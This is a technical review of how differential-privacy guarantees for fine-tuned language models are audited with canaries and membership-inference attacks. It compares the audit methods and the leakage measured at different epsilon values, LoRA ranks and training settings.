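Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski showed in 2023 how to audit with a single training run, according to *Let's Ask Gauss* (Agrawal, Wei and colleagues, 2026). The auditor creates many canaries and flips a separate coin for each to decide whether it goes into the training data. After training, the auditor ranks the canaries by score, guesses "member" for the highest and "non-member" for the lowest, and abstains on the rest.

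If δ = 0, each guess is right with probability at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε), even if the auditor already knows how all the other coins landed. The chance of k or more correct guesses is therefore no higher than the chance of k or more heads when a coin with that probability of heads is flipped once per guess. The auditor sets k to the number of guesses that were right and reports the smallest ε at which the chance of k or more heads is at least 5%. For 80 correct guesses out of 100, that ε is about 0.96. A positive δ requires a small correction.

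The number of guesses limits the lower bound an audit can certify, as the number of runs did before. A perfect score on 100 guesses gives a lower bound on ε of only about 3.5. Making more guesses raises this limit, but the auditor then has to include canaries with less distinctive scores.

One-run audits are also loose for DP-SGD. The biased coin describes a procedure that leaks as much as ε allows on every guess, like the program that reports whether Jessie has a cancer record. DP-SGD, which adds Gaussian noise, leaks that much only in rare cases. Agrawal and colleagues tested the original one-run method on an image classifier trained with ε = 8. It returned a lower bound of about 3.3, even though the auditor saw every update.

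Audits with access only to the final model give weaker and less stable lower bounds. *Detectability without Interference* (2026) audited image classifiers in one run with several kinds of canary. At ε = 1, every kind gave a lower bound close to zero. At ε = 10, the average bounds in one comparison were 0.72 and 0.98, with a spread of about 0.4 between runs, so repeating an audit could give a noticeably different bound.

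### Using the shape of the trade-off curve

An ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ depends on outcomes far rarer than an audit can observe. For the procedure with μ = 1, the pair (4.38, 10⁻⁵) was exact only at an FPR of about one in two million, whereas audits measure FPRs of around 1%. Newer audits compare the measured error rates with the whole trade-off curve instead of a single (ε, δ) pair.

The 1,000-run example shows how much this can matter. With the same confidence limits, an FPR of 3.07% and a TPR of 27.2%, the lower bound on μ is

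μ ≥ Φ⁻¹(0.272) − Φ⁻¹(0.0307) ≈ 1.26.

This result would refute a claim by the developer that the training satisfied Gaussian DP with μ = 1. If the procedure's curve is Gaussian, a μ of 1.26 means an ε of about 5.7 at δ = 10⁻⁵, whereas the direct method gave 2.2 from the same counts.

The conversion to ε is reliable only if the assumption about the curve is correct. The cancer-record program has ε = 3 and gives the right answer 95.3% of the time. An auditor who assumed its curve was Gaussian would estimate a μ of 3.34 and report an ε of about 19. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) warns that this extrapolation can inflate audit results, and notes that several well-known audits described as tight or nearly tight relied on it. The assumption is reasonable for DP-SGD, which often has a nearly Gaussian curve, but an auditor looking for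 bugs cannot be sure that the code runs DP-SGD correctly.

Mahloujifar, Melis and Chaudhuri (2025) extended the one-run method to audit a whole trade-off curve. Their audit takes a stated curve and tests whether the number of correct guesses is compatible with it. On the image classifier with ε = 8, it raised the lower bound from 3.3 to 4.7.

Agrawal and colleagues improved on this by keeping the canaries' scores instead of reducing each one to a guess. They give each canary its own coordinate of the gradient, where it contributes the maximum length C whenever it is in the batch. A canary's score is the sum of the noisy gradient's values at its coordinate over all T steps, divided by √T. With C = 1, absent canaries' scores are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Included canaries' scores are close to normal with mean q√T and a slightly larger standard deviation. In their test, with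 q = 0.082, T = 2,500 and σ = 2.62, the two means were about 1.6 standard deviations apart.

The auditor estimates the mean and standard deviation of each group, builds a 95% confidence region around these four estimates, and reports the smallest ε in that region. The resulting lower bound was about 6.7 for the classifier with ε = 8. With 100 canaries, this method gave tighter bounds than the two earlier methods did with nearly 2,500.

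This precision requires an auditor who sees every update and can choose the canaries' gradients. It also requires that ordinary records add almost nothing at the canaries' coordinates. Agrawal and colleagues checked this by comparing the scores of absent canaries with pure noise and found a close match except in the extreme tails, where they had few samples.

They also planted three bugs in the training code. The developer's claim was ε = 8 in every case.

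| Training code | True ε | Original one-run audit | Whole-curve audit | Gaussian audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 8.0 | 3.3 | 4.7 | 6.7 |
| Noise set for half the actual clipping length | 22.0 | 5.5 | 9.4 | 15.8 |
| Twice as many steps as the accountant counted | 12.1 | 4.3 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Twice the sampling rate that the accountant used | 18.9 | 5.5 | 9.4 | 16.2 |

An audit detects a bug here if its lower bound on ε exceeds the claimed value of 8. The Gaussian audit detected all three bugs, and the whole-curve audit detected two. The original one-run audit detected none, even when the true ε was nearly three times the claimed value.

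### Auditing a model after training

All these methods need the developer's cooperation, because somebody has to insert canaries or retrain the model. In *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run*, Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues (2026) audit a finished model using records known to be in its training data and others known not to be. A regulator could audit the clinic's chatbot this way if it had reliable lists of both kinds of records.

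Without coin flips to decide membership, members and non-members may differ in ways unrelated to the model, such as when the texts were written. To avoid attributing such differences to the model, Cebere and colleagues first train a separate classifier that never uses the audited model. It estimates each record's propensity score π, the probability that the record is a member given only its content. If π is 50%, the content doesn't indicate membership either way, and the audit keeps the attacker's guess. If π is higher, the audit keeps the guess with probability (1 − π)/π, which is one in four at π = 80% and one in 99 at π = 99%. The same rule applies in reverse when π is below 50%. The remaining guesses then go through the whole-curve version of the one-run test.

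Cebere and colleagues tried this on a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, using passages written by a second GPT-2 as the non-members. The lower bound on μ was between 0.17 and 0.21 after 37 passes over the data and between 0.67 and 0.76 after 150 passes, depending on the classifier used to estimate π. Without the correction, the bound after 150 passes would have been 1.86.

The audit is valid only if the classifier doesn't understate the differences between the groups. Other researchers can challenge the estimates by building a better classifier, but nobody can prove that the estimates are correct. The analysis also assumes that the records in each group are independent draws, which is doubtful for emails from the same thread or several conversations with one patient.

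The distributions of members and non-members must also overlap. When Cebere and colleagues used Enron emails as members and spam as non-members, a classifier could tell them apart with an AUC of about 0.98. The corrected lower bound on epsilon was zero, because almost any successful guess could have come from the difference between the two collections.

### Canaries for language models

The choice of canary can matter as much as the statistics. In *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models*, Panda, Tang and colleagues (2025) compared canaries made of an ordinary passage followed by a short secret, usually a single token. They made 1,000 canaries, added half of them to a fine-tuning dataset of conversations in which people describe themselves, and attacked the fine-tuned model with a simple loss threshold. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model fine-tuned without differential privacy, the attack's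 success depended heavily on the choice of secret.

| Secret at the end of the canary | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|
| A random token | 4.2% |
| The token the model considers least likely | 7.2% |
| One of the rarest tokens in the dataset | 15.0% |
| An unlikely pair of tokens | 19.2% |
| A new token added to the vocabulary | 49.6% |

A language model stores a separate row of weights for each token in its vocabulary. If a new token appears only in the canaries, training on a canary changes a row that no other text uses, so the model's behaviour on that token reveals the canary's presence. The model trained on each canary about once on average. With random batches, around 37% of the canaries would never have been used in training, so a TPR of 49.6% is not far below the highest any attack could reach.

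The attack's success also depended on what the model was trained to predict. The figures in the table come from training to predict only the secret. When Panda and colleagues trained the same model to predict the whole passage, the TPR for new tokens fell to 13.2%.

They then audited GPT-2 models fine-tuned with differential privacy at ε = 4, using the one-run method with 1,000 canaries and 100 guesses. The auditor saw only the final model's token probabilities. Across two datasets, with both full fine-tuning and LoRA, new-token canaries gave 95% confidence lower bounds on ε between 0.74 and 1.24, compared with at most 0.13 for random-token canaries.

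An audited ε of about 1 was an advance for language models, but this audit could not have exposed a false claim of ε = 4. Panda and colleagues note that even 100 correct guesses out of 100 would have given a lower bound of only 2.99 at 99% confidence. The result also depended on each canary appearing about 100 times during training. When the researchers cut this to about once and adjusted the noise to keep ε at 4, the lower bound was zero.

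An audit can validly use a token that exists only in the audit and that no patient would type, because differential privacy has to protect every possible record. But the result is weak evidence about leakage from ordinary conversations. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, wanted canaries that were easy to detect but still resembled real data. They prompted Gemma 3, an open-weight model from Google, to write plausible internal emails for an energy company, and raised the sampling temperature. A higher temperature makes the model choose unlikely words more often, so the emails range from slightly odd to almost random.

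These canaries contain no private information, so an auditor can read them freely. The auditor can also insert several copies of each to test how much a group of similar records leaks, without putting anyone's real emails at extra risk.

Mitchell and colleagues inserted 3,000 canaries into the Enron emails and held out another 3,000. They scored each canary by how much more probable it was under the fine-tuned model than under the pre-trained one. They calculated Φ⁻¹(TPR) − Φ⁻¹(FPR) at many cut-offs and took the largest value as their estimate of μ. They also added half a count to each tally, so that a perfect attack gives 7.17 instead of infinity. The result is an estimate with a confidence interval, and choosing the best cut-off tends to push it upwards, so it is weaker evidence than a certified lower bound.

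With ten copies of each canary and no differential privacy, the attack perfectly separated the highest-temperature canaries on the 12-billion-parameter Gemma. Strings of random tokens worked less well unless there were 30 copies of each. In tests on a smaller Gemma, the best temperature rose with the LoRA rank, from about 1 or below at rank 4 to 2 at rank 64. A canary can be too unusual to leak, seemingly because a low-rank correction has too little capacity to memorise text to which the pre-trained model assigns very low probability.

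Their tests with DP-SGD used a noise multiplier of only 1/256, which gives a formal guarantee of μ ≈ 13,000 by their calculation. That guarantee is meaningless in practice, and the tests cannot show how much a model with ε = 8 would leak. They do show that an auditor can miss a leak because of the choice of canary. With one copy of each canary, the synthetic emails produced an estimate of μ above 1.35, which corresponds to a TPR of 75% at an FPR of 25%, and none of the older canaries did.

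### What the attacker can see

Describing an audit by what the attacker sees and can insert is clearer than calling it "white-box" or "black-box". Researchers often use those terms, but Modi and colleagues point out that the literature uses them inconsistently. An attacker may see only the model's outputs, the final weights, or every update during training. The inserted canary may be a piece of text or a gradient that the attacker chooses directly.

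A lower bound found with little access also applies to attackers with more access, because they can ignore the extra information. The bound of about 1 that Panda and colleagues found from token probabilities therefore holds for someone who downloads the weights. But the 6.7 that Agrawal and colleagues measured using every update does not mean that someone with only the final model could do as well. The reported ε covers an attacker who sees every update, so an audit at any level of access can refute it.

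Some attackers see only text that the model has generated. To test this case, Mitchell and colleagues generated 100,000 emails from a fine-tuned Gemma, fine-tuned a second model on them, and attacked the second model. Training on many emails combines the weak signals about each canary that are spread across them. The attack was clearly weaker than one on the original model, but it still detected membership and could complete the endings of some canaries. These models were trained without differential privacy, so the test shows only that releasing generated text instead of the model does not by itself prevent leakage.

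Attacks on the final weights have come close to the accountant's ε in special settings. Agrawal and colleagues cite an audit that did so by choosing the worst starting weights. Annamalai and colleagues found that audits with ordinary starting weights and inserted records were far from tight, except for simple models such as logistic regression. The gap could mean that hiding the updates protects people, or that auditors haven't found the best attacks.

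### When the audit finds nothing

A lower bound above the claimed ε refutes the claim, as it did for shuffled training, provided that both use the same δ and the same definition of neighbouring datasets. A lower bound below the claimed ε does not establish that the claim is true, because a 95% confidence level limits only the chance of wrongly refuting a true claim. The chance of missing a real violation depends on the attack, the canaries and the number of trials. For example, the original one-run audit of the planted bugs returned a valid lower bound of 5.5, at 95% confidence, for a program whose true ε was 22. Annamalai and colleagues therefore claim too much when they write that if an auditor fails to refute a guarantee, clients can be assured at some level of confidence that the software satisfies it.

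Modi and colleagues show how large the gap between the two kinds of evidence can be. They modified DP-SGD to periodically score each training record, for example by gradient length, and drop the highest-scoring ones. Canaries tend to score highly because auditors design them to be unusual. With this filter, a broad set of audits that inserted records and saw only the final model returned an ε close to zero, and the model was almost as accurate as before.

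The proven ε is the same with or without filtering. Each score depends only on the record and the noisy model, and two neighbouring datasets remain neighbouring after their highest-scoring records are removed, so the usual accounting still applies. Modi and colleagues say that either filtered training is more private than the theory can show, or auditors need better tests.

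## How much privately fine-tuned language models leak in tests

Auditors choose canaries that are likely to leak. Attacks on the ordinary records used to privately fine-tune a language model usually find much less leakage, even when ε is so large that the guarantee rules out almost nothing.

### Attacks on privately fine-tuned models

*In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Lu, Chi and colleagues, 2025) tests ten membership attacks on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, fine-tuned with LoRA and DP-SGD at ε = 10, 50 and 100. One of the attacks, introduced in the paper, puts related text in the prompt and measures how much the probability of the record rises. The probability tends to rise less for members, because the model has already learned most of what it can from them. At ε = 10, the ten AUCs ranged from 0.501 to 0.524. At ε = 100,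 the highest was 0.537.

In *Can Differentially Private Fine-tuning LLMs Protect Against Privacy Attacks?*, Du, Liu and Cao (2025) attacked GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion weights) after fine-tuning it on 10,000 news articles. Their attack, SPV-MIA, prompts the model to generate text like its training data and fine-tunes a reference model on that text. It then compares how each model's probability for a passage changes when the wording changes slightly. Without differential privacy, the AUC was 0.978 after full fine-tuning and above 0.8 with LoRA. With differential privacy, it was about 0.58 for all four fine-tuning methods they tested, and lowering ε further made little difference. The 0.58 may partly reflect differences between the members and non-members, which came from separate parts of the dataset.

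Du and colleagues also planted roughly 90 copies of a secret code in encyclopaedia text, making up 0.25% of the training samples. They had each model generate 1,000 candidate codes and ranked the true code among them by its loss. The true code ranked at the very top for GPT-2 models fine-tuned without differential privacy, either fully or with LoRA. Differential privacy reduced this memorisation sharply, even at ε = 50. A per-record guarantee of 50 puts no practical limit on what 90 copies can reveal, so the noise protected the code far better than the theory guarantees.

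A simple loss attack gives similar results. Against the GPT-2 models fine-tuned on 300 records in *LLM-CEG*, its AUC was 0.515 at ε = 8, 0.516 at ε = 2 and 0.513 at ε = 0.5. The training loss after ten passes over the data varied much more, from 0.15 without differential privacy to 1.04 at ε = 8 and 6.08 at ε = 0.5. A loss of 6.08 corresponds to a perplexity of about 440, so that model had learned little about the records that it could leak.

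*Leaky Students* (2026) shows the same problem in only some of its tests. It studies on-policy distillation, in which a small model (here Qwen3-1.7B) learns from a larger model's feedback on the small model's own answers. DP-LoRA is LoRA trained with DP-SGD.

| Task | Training | Gain in score over the original model (points) | AUC | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Full | 5.00 | 0.916 | 41.8% |
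| | LoRA | 2.50 | 0.646 | 9.8% |
| | DP-LoRA | 1.67 | 0.490 | 1.4% |
| Medical questions | Full | 3.98 | 0.967 | 74.0% |
| | LoRA | 2.46 | 0.787 | 26.8% |
| | DP-LoRA | 0.04 | 0.504 | 2.3% |
| Code | Full | 0.57 | 0.847 | 43.4% |
| | LoRA | 0.14 | 0.659 | 14.6% |
| | DP-LoRA | 0.07 | 0.510 | 2.7% |

On medical questions, private training removed nearly all the benefit of fine-tuning along with the leakage. In mathematics, the private model kept two-thirds of LoRA's gain and the attack still did no better than guessing, so failure to learn cannot explain every low attack score.

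*Pop Quiz Attack* (2026) reports a much more successful attack, with an average AUC of 0.873 against undefended models and 0.708 against models with a defence based on differential privacy. An AUC of 0.708 is well above chance, so near-random scores are common but not universal for privately trained models. It would still be consistent with any guarantee with ε above about 0.9.

### Scores that do not follow epsilon

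If an attack's success rate fell steadily with ε, researchers could use it to judge which values of ε are safe. In *Empirical Calibration and Metric Differential Privacy in Language Models*, Faustini, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) looked for such an attack. They fine-tuned text classifiers based on GPT-2 and on BERT, an older language model from Google, at values of ε from 1 to a million. The attacks did poorly even without differential privacy, so the researchers deliberately overfitted the models to produce a clearer signal.

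For GPT-2 trained to recognise grammatical sentences, a shadow-model attack had an AUC of 0.608 without differential privacy, 0.520 at ε = 1,000,000 and 0.514 at ε = 1. Nearly all the reduction had therefore occurred at an ε too large to provide a meaningful guarantee. Clipping may account for some of it, since Mitchell and colleagues note that clipping and random sampling can affect memorisation even without noise. By contrast, an attack that compares a sentence with slightly altered versions did better against BERT as ε fell, with an AUC of 0.528 at ε = 1,000,000 and 0.649 at ε = 1.

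Faustini and colleagues conclude that membership attacks are unsuitable for calibrating privacy in language models. Their GPT-2 classifiers had only 3,072 trainable weights and so could memorise little, but Du and colleagues and *LLM-CEG* report the same flat pattern in models that generate text. An AUC of 0.51 at ε = 8 is therefore no reason to choose ε = 8, because the same attack might also score 0.51 at ε = 1,000.

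### LoRA and full fine-tuning

Several of these tests combine differential privacy with LoRA, which reduces leakage on its own. Lu and colleagues attribute their near-random scores to both. Amit, Goldsteen and Farkash found earlier that DP-SGD and DP-LoRA, at ε = 2, were the best defences for most of the classifiers they fine-tuned on tweets and film reviews. LoRA alone also lowered the risk considerably, with almost no loss of accuracy.

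Ilić and colleagues isolated the effect of LoRA by fine-tuning three models on the same news text with and without it, in both cases without differential privacy. Their attack, EZ-MIA, uses only the positions in a passage where the fine-tuned model's top prediction for the next token is wrong. At each position, it measures how much fine-tuning changed the log-probability of the correct token. The score is the sum of the increases divided by the sum of the decreases. For example, changes of +0.9, +0.5, +0.1 and −0.2 give a score of 1.5/0.2, or 7.5.

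These positions are informative because the gradient raises the correct token's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. If the model already predicts a token confidently, training barely changes its score, whether or not the passage was in the training data.

| Model | Full fine-tuning: AUC | TPR at 1% FPR | LoRA: AUC | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
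| GPT-2 (124 million weights) | 0.993 | 82.6% | 0.553 | 1.5% |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion) | 0.998 | 98.6% | 0.835 | 7.7% |
| Llama-2 (7 billion) | 0.999 | 99.0% | 0.840 | 17.6% |

GPT-2 shows the most striking fall, but it is the smallest model. LoRA protects less as models grow, and its benefit depends on the data. On a different set of news articles, the attack identified 46.7% of members for a Llama-2 model trained with LoRA, compared with 39.4% for a fully fine-tuned GPT-2.

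*JUMP* (2026) found a similar gap in diffusion language models, which fill in masked words over several passes instead of writing from left to right. In a test on text from scientific papers, its attack had an AUC of 0.938 after full fine-tuning and between 0.512 and 0.675 with LoRA, depending on the rank. Higher ranks also leaked more in the tests by Lu and colleagues, but only slightly for their strongest attack, whose AUC rose from 0.802 at rank 32 to 0.813 at rank 64.

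With differential privacy (DP), the choice of fine-tuning method has less effect on leakage and more on accuracy. Du and colleagues found the same attack AUC of about 0.58 for both methods, and judged that full fine-tuning best balanced leakage and accuracy. Among the methods that train fewer parameters, LoRA and P-tuning, which trains a short artificial prompt, came next. They advise against prefix-tuning, which trains a few extra vectors in each layer, because DP noise made the resulting models very inaccurate.

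### Why ordinary records leak so little

The accountant's calculation assumes that the target record's clipped gradient has the full length C in every batch that includes it. Many real records have shorter gradients, and a per-example analysis uses their actual lengths instead of C. In the clinic's run with all 10,000 conversations in every batch, ten steps and σ = 3.16, the guarantee for everyone is μ = 1. If one patient's gradients are never longer than a fifth of C, the guarantee for that patient is μ = 0.2. The best possible attack at an FPR of 1% then has a TPR of 1.7% instead of 9.2%, and ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ is about 0.7 instead of 4.4.

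Not every patient gets a smaller ε. A patient with very unusual symptoms may have gradients that reach the limit at every step, and if the developer sets the limit very low, almost every record's gradient will reach it. A developer also can't simply publish each patient's smaller ε, because gradient lengths depend on the private data and can reveal something about it.

The accountant also assumes an attacker who knows every other record. *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large Epsilon Defend Against Practical Membership Inference* (Lowy, Li and colleagues, 2024) analyzes an attacker without that knowledge, who knows a pool of 2n records and that the developer picked half of them at random. This attacker has unlimited computing power but has to average over all possible choices of the other records. The paper defines a parameter, here written ε′, that limits this attacker in the same way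 that ε limits the usual one. If the attacker starts with even odds, the chance of a correct guess is at most 1/(1 + e^−ε′).

One simulation separates the effect of easy data from that of the attacker's ignorance. The training set has six records drawn from a normal distribution, and the procedure picks an item from a short list, favouring items close to the data.

| What the limit covers | Parameter | Largest chance of a correct guess |
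|---|---|---|
| Any dataset, attacker knows all the other records | 28.5 | practically 100% |
| Datasets drawn from this pool, attacker knows all the other records | 5 | 99.3% |
| Datasets drawn from this pool, attacker knows only the pool | 2.14 | 89.5% |

Most of the fall in the parameter occurs because the data are easier to protect than the worst case. When Lowy and colleagues added two extreme outliers to the pool in another simulation, the attacker's ignorance mattered far more. The limit was ε = 10 for an attacker who knew all the other records and ε′ = 0.123 for one who knew only the pool. The lower limit allows a correct guess at most 53% of the time. The outliers are so large that an attacker who doesn't know whether the training set includes them cannot detect the effect of a typical record.

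These results prove that a large ε can be compatible with strong protection against a realistic attacker, but they don't prove this for a fine-tuned language model. The paper analyses single computations, such as picking an item or publishing a noisy average, not thousands of DP-SGD steps. The simulations above use only six records because computing time grows exponentially with dataset size. Attackers may also learn more about the dataset later, and the new limits do not add up across releases as ordinary ones do. Lowy and colleagues construct a procedure that satisfies their definition with ε′ = 0.69 but has no finite ε, and they do not recommend their definition as a substitute for differential privacy.

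### What attackers can see, and how good they are

Most attackers see only the finished model, and later training can partly overwrite what a record contributed earlier. Lu and colleagues tested this in training without differential privacy. They split the training data into ten parts and used them in the same order on each pass. With a constant learning rate, records in the last parts were clearly easier to detect. An attacker who saw every update would still have the evidence from the earlier parts.

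Faustini and colleagues make a more direct comparison, using BERT classifiers trained on short film reviews. An attacker who sees individual gradients tries to reconstruct the text, and the researchers measure how much of the original word sequence it recovers on a scale from 0 to 1. The score was 0.65 without noise. It fell to 0.46 with the noise used for ε = 1,000,000, to 0.27 at 10,000 and to 0.03 at 100. Shadow-model membership attacks on the finished classifiers had AUCs of about 0.5 at all these noise levels. The two attacks have different aims, but the result suggests that access to gradients makes the effect of noise much easier to measure.

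The choice of attack also affects how much leakage a test finds. In *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models* (2026), a shadow-model attack averaged an AUC of 0.75 against privately trained models after full fine-tuning, while a less compute-intensive version with a ready-made reference model averaged about 0.52. Against private LoRA models, the averages were about 0.55 and 0.51, so only the stronger attack showed a clear difference between the two fine-tuning methods. Many of the near-random scores in other studies come from attacks more like the weaker one.

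Canary audits support all of these explanations, because lower bounds on ε rise when auditors use more unusual records, see more of the training or improve the attack. But the audits used different models and datasets, so they cannot show how much each factor contributes for any one fine-tuned model. The reason for low leakage matters to patients because protection that depends on weak attacks can disappear when someone publishes a better one, and patients with unusual records don't benefit from protection that depends on having an ordinary record.

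### Different leakage at the same epsilon

*Empirical Privacy Variance*, by Hu and colleagues, tests whether models with the same ε and δ leak similar amounts. The researchers fine-tuned two sizes of GPT-2 on about 33,500 Enron emails, and Llama-2 models on invented author profiles. For each ε, they varied the batch size, number of steps and learning rate, recalculating σ each time to keep the guarantee the same. They tried 23 combinations for the smaller GPT-2, 15 for the larger one, and 60 or 75 for the 7-billion-weight Llama-2, each with three or four random seeds. They discarded any model that achieved less than 90% of the best model's improvement over the pre-trained one, which excluded models that had barely learned.

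They used three scores for memorisation.

- The adversarial compression ratio is the length of a secret divided by the length of the shortest prompt found that makes the model produce it. A 32-token email signature that a 16-token prompt can draw out scores 2.
- The verbatim memorisation ratio is the share of ten attempts in which the model, given the start of a secret, completes it exactly.
- The attribute inference ratio is the share of authors whose genre appears in at least one of ten answers to a question about what they write.

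The first two scores are averages over 13 secrets from the emails, such as signatures and recipient lists, and the third is an average over 52 authors. Hu and colleagues chose the secrets partly because a model trained without differential privacy had memorised them, so the scores are higher than they would be for randomly chosen facts.

The earlier finding about Llama-2 models used the third score. Those models, when trained with ε = 8 on the largest author dataset, could reveal few of the genres or more than 80%, depending on the settings. The pre-trained model got 13.5% by guessing, and a model fine-tuned without privacy on the original dataset got 100%. The spread between settings grew with ε and model size, and was greater with full fine-tuning than with LoRA.

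Random variation between runs accounts for some of the spread but not most of it. For the smaller GPT-2 at ε = 8, the compression ratio had a standard deviation of 0.41 across settings and 0.19 across random seeds. At ε = 1, both standard deviations were 0.06, so the settings had no visible effect beyond chance.

### Which settings increase memorisation

Hu and colleagues fitted a linear regression of the memorisation score on the logarithms of the three settings, for the smaller GPT-2 at ε = 4 and for Llama-2 at ε = 16.

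| Setting | Coefficient for GPT-2 (compression ratio) | Coefficient for Llama-2 (genres recovered) |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size | 0.13 | 0.029 |
| Number of steps | 0.37 | 0.048 |
| Learning rate | 0.51 | 0.068 |

The two columns use different scales, but the order is the same in both, and every coefficient is statistically significant. Increasing any setting raised memorisation, even though larger batches and more steps required a larger σ to keep ε constant. The learning rate had the largest effect, although the accountant doesn't use it to calculate ε.

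Developers often choose larger batches, more steps and higher learning rates because these make private models more accurate at a given ε. The gain in accuracy therefore tends to come with more memorisation, which comparing accuracy against ε does not reveal. Hu and colleagues propose three rules for choosing between two sets of settings with the same guarantee.

1. If one set is lower on at least one setting and higher on none, prefer it.
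2. If the learning rate and the product of batch size and steps are equal, prefer the larger batch. For example, 64 steps with batches of 1,024 should leak less than 128 steps with batches of 512.
3. If the product of batch size, steps and learning rate is equal, prefer the lower learning rate.

The second rule fits an earlier finding by Amit, Goldsteen and Farkash that larger batches protected well against membership attacks in models trained without differential privacy. For the same number of passes over the data, a larger batch means fewer steps.

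Hu and colleagues pick one model from many by first setting a minimum accuracy. They then apply the third, second and first rules, in that order, and choose the least accurate model that remains. In nearly all their tests, this model memorised less than either the most accurate model or the least accurate one that met the minimum. The procedure takes little work because it doesn't require measuring leakage. But the rules come from two families of models and two datasets, and the researchers treat the regression as exploratory.

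### Possible causes of the spread

One possible cause is that the final models have different true values of ε, all below the reported one. To test this, Hu and colleagues audited fully fine-tuned GPT-2 models using new-token canaries. The audited lower bound varied between settings, but at ε = 8 its rank correlation with the compression ratio was only −0.13. It tracked accuracy instead. When they raised the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.003, memorisation of the email secrets increased, but the test loss got worse and the audited ε fell. The canaries were artificial sequences, whereas the secrets were real text repeated across many emails, so the audit may have missed whatever made the secrets easier to recover.

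The models' privacy profiles could also differ. In calculations for three runs with (ε, δ) = (4, 10⁻⁶) and 150, 500 or 2,000 steps, the longer runs had a smaller ε at very small δ and a larger ε at large δ. Longer runs can therefore leak more in common outcomes and less in rare ones, which agrees with the earlier work on reconstruction attacks. This might explain the effects of batch size and steps, but it cannot explain the effect of the learning rate, which does not change the privacy profile.

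### Whether epsilon can certify a model

Hu and colleagues argue that ε cannot certify that a model trained with DP-SGD is safe. Suppose a regulator finds that a model with ε = 8 reveals few secrets, and declares any model with ε of 8 or less safe. Another developer could then train a model with the same or a smaller ε that reveals far more. Their measurements support this argument, because the number of facts recovered varied widely between models with the same ε.

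But the test measures recovery of facts, and every secret in the study appears in several records. A per-record ε of 8 barely limits the combined effect of those records. Each email secret appears in 24 to 925 emails. An author's genre appears in an average of 3.65 records in the original data, and in about 15 in the version that adds three paraphrases of each record.

Another of their experiments suggests that repetition is one cause of the spread. They doubled the author dataset either by paraphrasing the existing profiles or by adding 200 new authors. The spread in recovered genres was larger with the paraphrases, and with the new authors it was smaller even than in the original dataset.

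A per-author guarantee of ε = 1 would limit how often the genre could be recovered. If a model trained without an author's records guessed the genre correctly 13.5% of the time, as the pre-trained model did, the limit would be 13.5% × e, or about 37%, plus δ. A per-author ε of 8 would still allow 100%.

Hu and colleagues reply that the privacy unit matters less in their study because they compare models with the same guarantee and do not ask whether the guarantee is strong enough. This fairly defends the comparison, but not the broader claim about certification. They also trained on shuffled data but calculated ε for Poisson sampling, a mismatch they consider irrelevant to a comparison between models. The mismatch may matter, because the extra leakage from shuffling depends on σ and the number of batches, and both varied between their settings. Some models with the same reported ε may therefore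 have had different guarantees.

High memorisation scores also do not always mean that membership is easier to detect. In *Memorization Is Not Extraction* (2026), making a record reachable only through a special trigger reduced a memorisation score, but a membership attack using shadow models still scored a perfect 1.00 in all ten versions of the experiment. The variation that Hu and colleagues found in recovered facts therefore does not show that membership leakage varies by the same amount.

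If ε is correct and the training matches the proof, no membership attack on a model with ε = 1 can have a TPR above about 2.7% at an FPR of 1%, whatever learning rate the developer chose. A regulator could rely on that limit without testing the model. But the limit does not show which of two models leaks more in practice. At the same δ, a model with ε = 4 has a lower limit than one with ε = 8, yet it may leak more to real attackers because both models can leak far less than their limits allow.

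## When measured leakage exceeds the reported bound

Most attacks on privately fine-tuned models succeed far less often than ε allows. However, *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models* (Marek, Rossi and colleagues, ICLR 2026) reports a large set of tests, including attacks on models with ε = 0.1 that succeed much more often than that ε permits.

### The benchmark

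Marek and colleagues tested whether private fine-tuning protects data less when the pre-trained model has already seen similar text. They needed models with public pre-training data, so they mainly used five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights, and two GPT-Neo models. All seven were pre-trained on the Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection of mostly English text. The researchers fine-tuned them on six datasets and used numerical representations of sentences to measure how far each dataset was from the Pile.

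| Fine-tuning data | Relation to the Pile | Average distance |
|---|---|---|
| BookCorpus2, training part | Included in it | 0.0171 |
| GitHub code, validation part | Same source, held out | 0.0180 |
| BookCorpus2, validation part | Same source, held out | 0.0193 |
| Enron emails, validation part | Same source, held out | 0.0202 |
| SAMSum (chats with summaries) | Different source, English | 0.0250 |
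| GermanWiki (German Wikipedia) | Different source and language | 0.0556 |

They compared full fine-tuning, LoRA, prefix-tuning and training only the last layer, with settings that gave the four methods similar validation losses on each dataset. They joined all the text in a dataset, cut it into chunks of 256 tokens, and treated each chunk as the privacy unit.

The main attack, RMIA, divides the target model's loss on a text by a number based on a reference model's loss. It then checks how many comparison texts have a higher ratio, since a low ratio suggests membership. In the strongest version, the reference is a shadow model fine-tuned in the same way as the target, on other records from the same dataset. A weaker version uses the pre-trained Pythia 1B.

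### What the researchers concluded

Their main finding is that data close to the pre-training data leaks more. For Pythia 1B at ε = 8, the shadow-model attack had an average AUC of 0.78 on the four Pile datasets and 0.73 on the other two. The average was higher on the Pile datasets for six of the seven models trained on the Pile. The exception is the larger GPT-Neo, with 0.81 on the Pile datasets and 0.84 on the others.

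Overlap with the pre-training data seemed to matter less than similarity to it. On Pythia 1B, the AUC was 0.76 for BookCorpus2 text seen in pre-training and 0.77 for held-out text from the same source. But similarity alone does not predict the scores well, since SAMSum's average was 0.78, about the same as for the Pile datasets. Only GermanWiki was clearly lower, at 0.67.

Marek and colleagues also found LoRA the most protective method overall. At ε = 0.1, its average AUC was 0.52 on the Pile datasets, compared with 0.75 for full fine-tuning. At ε = 8, however, training only the last layer did marginally better on the Pile datasets, and prefix-tuning did marginally better on the other two. *Auditing Empirical Privacy Protection of Private LLM Adaptations*, an earlier version of the work, named both LoRA and prefix-tuning as the most protective methods.

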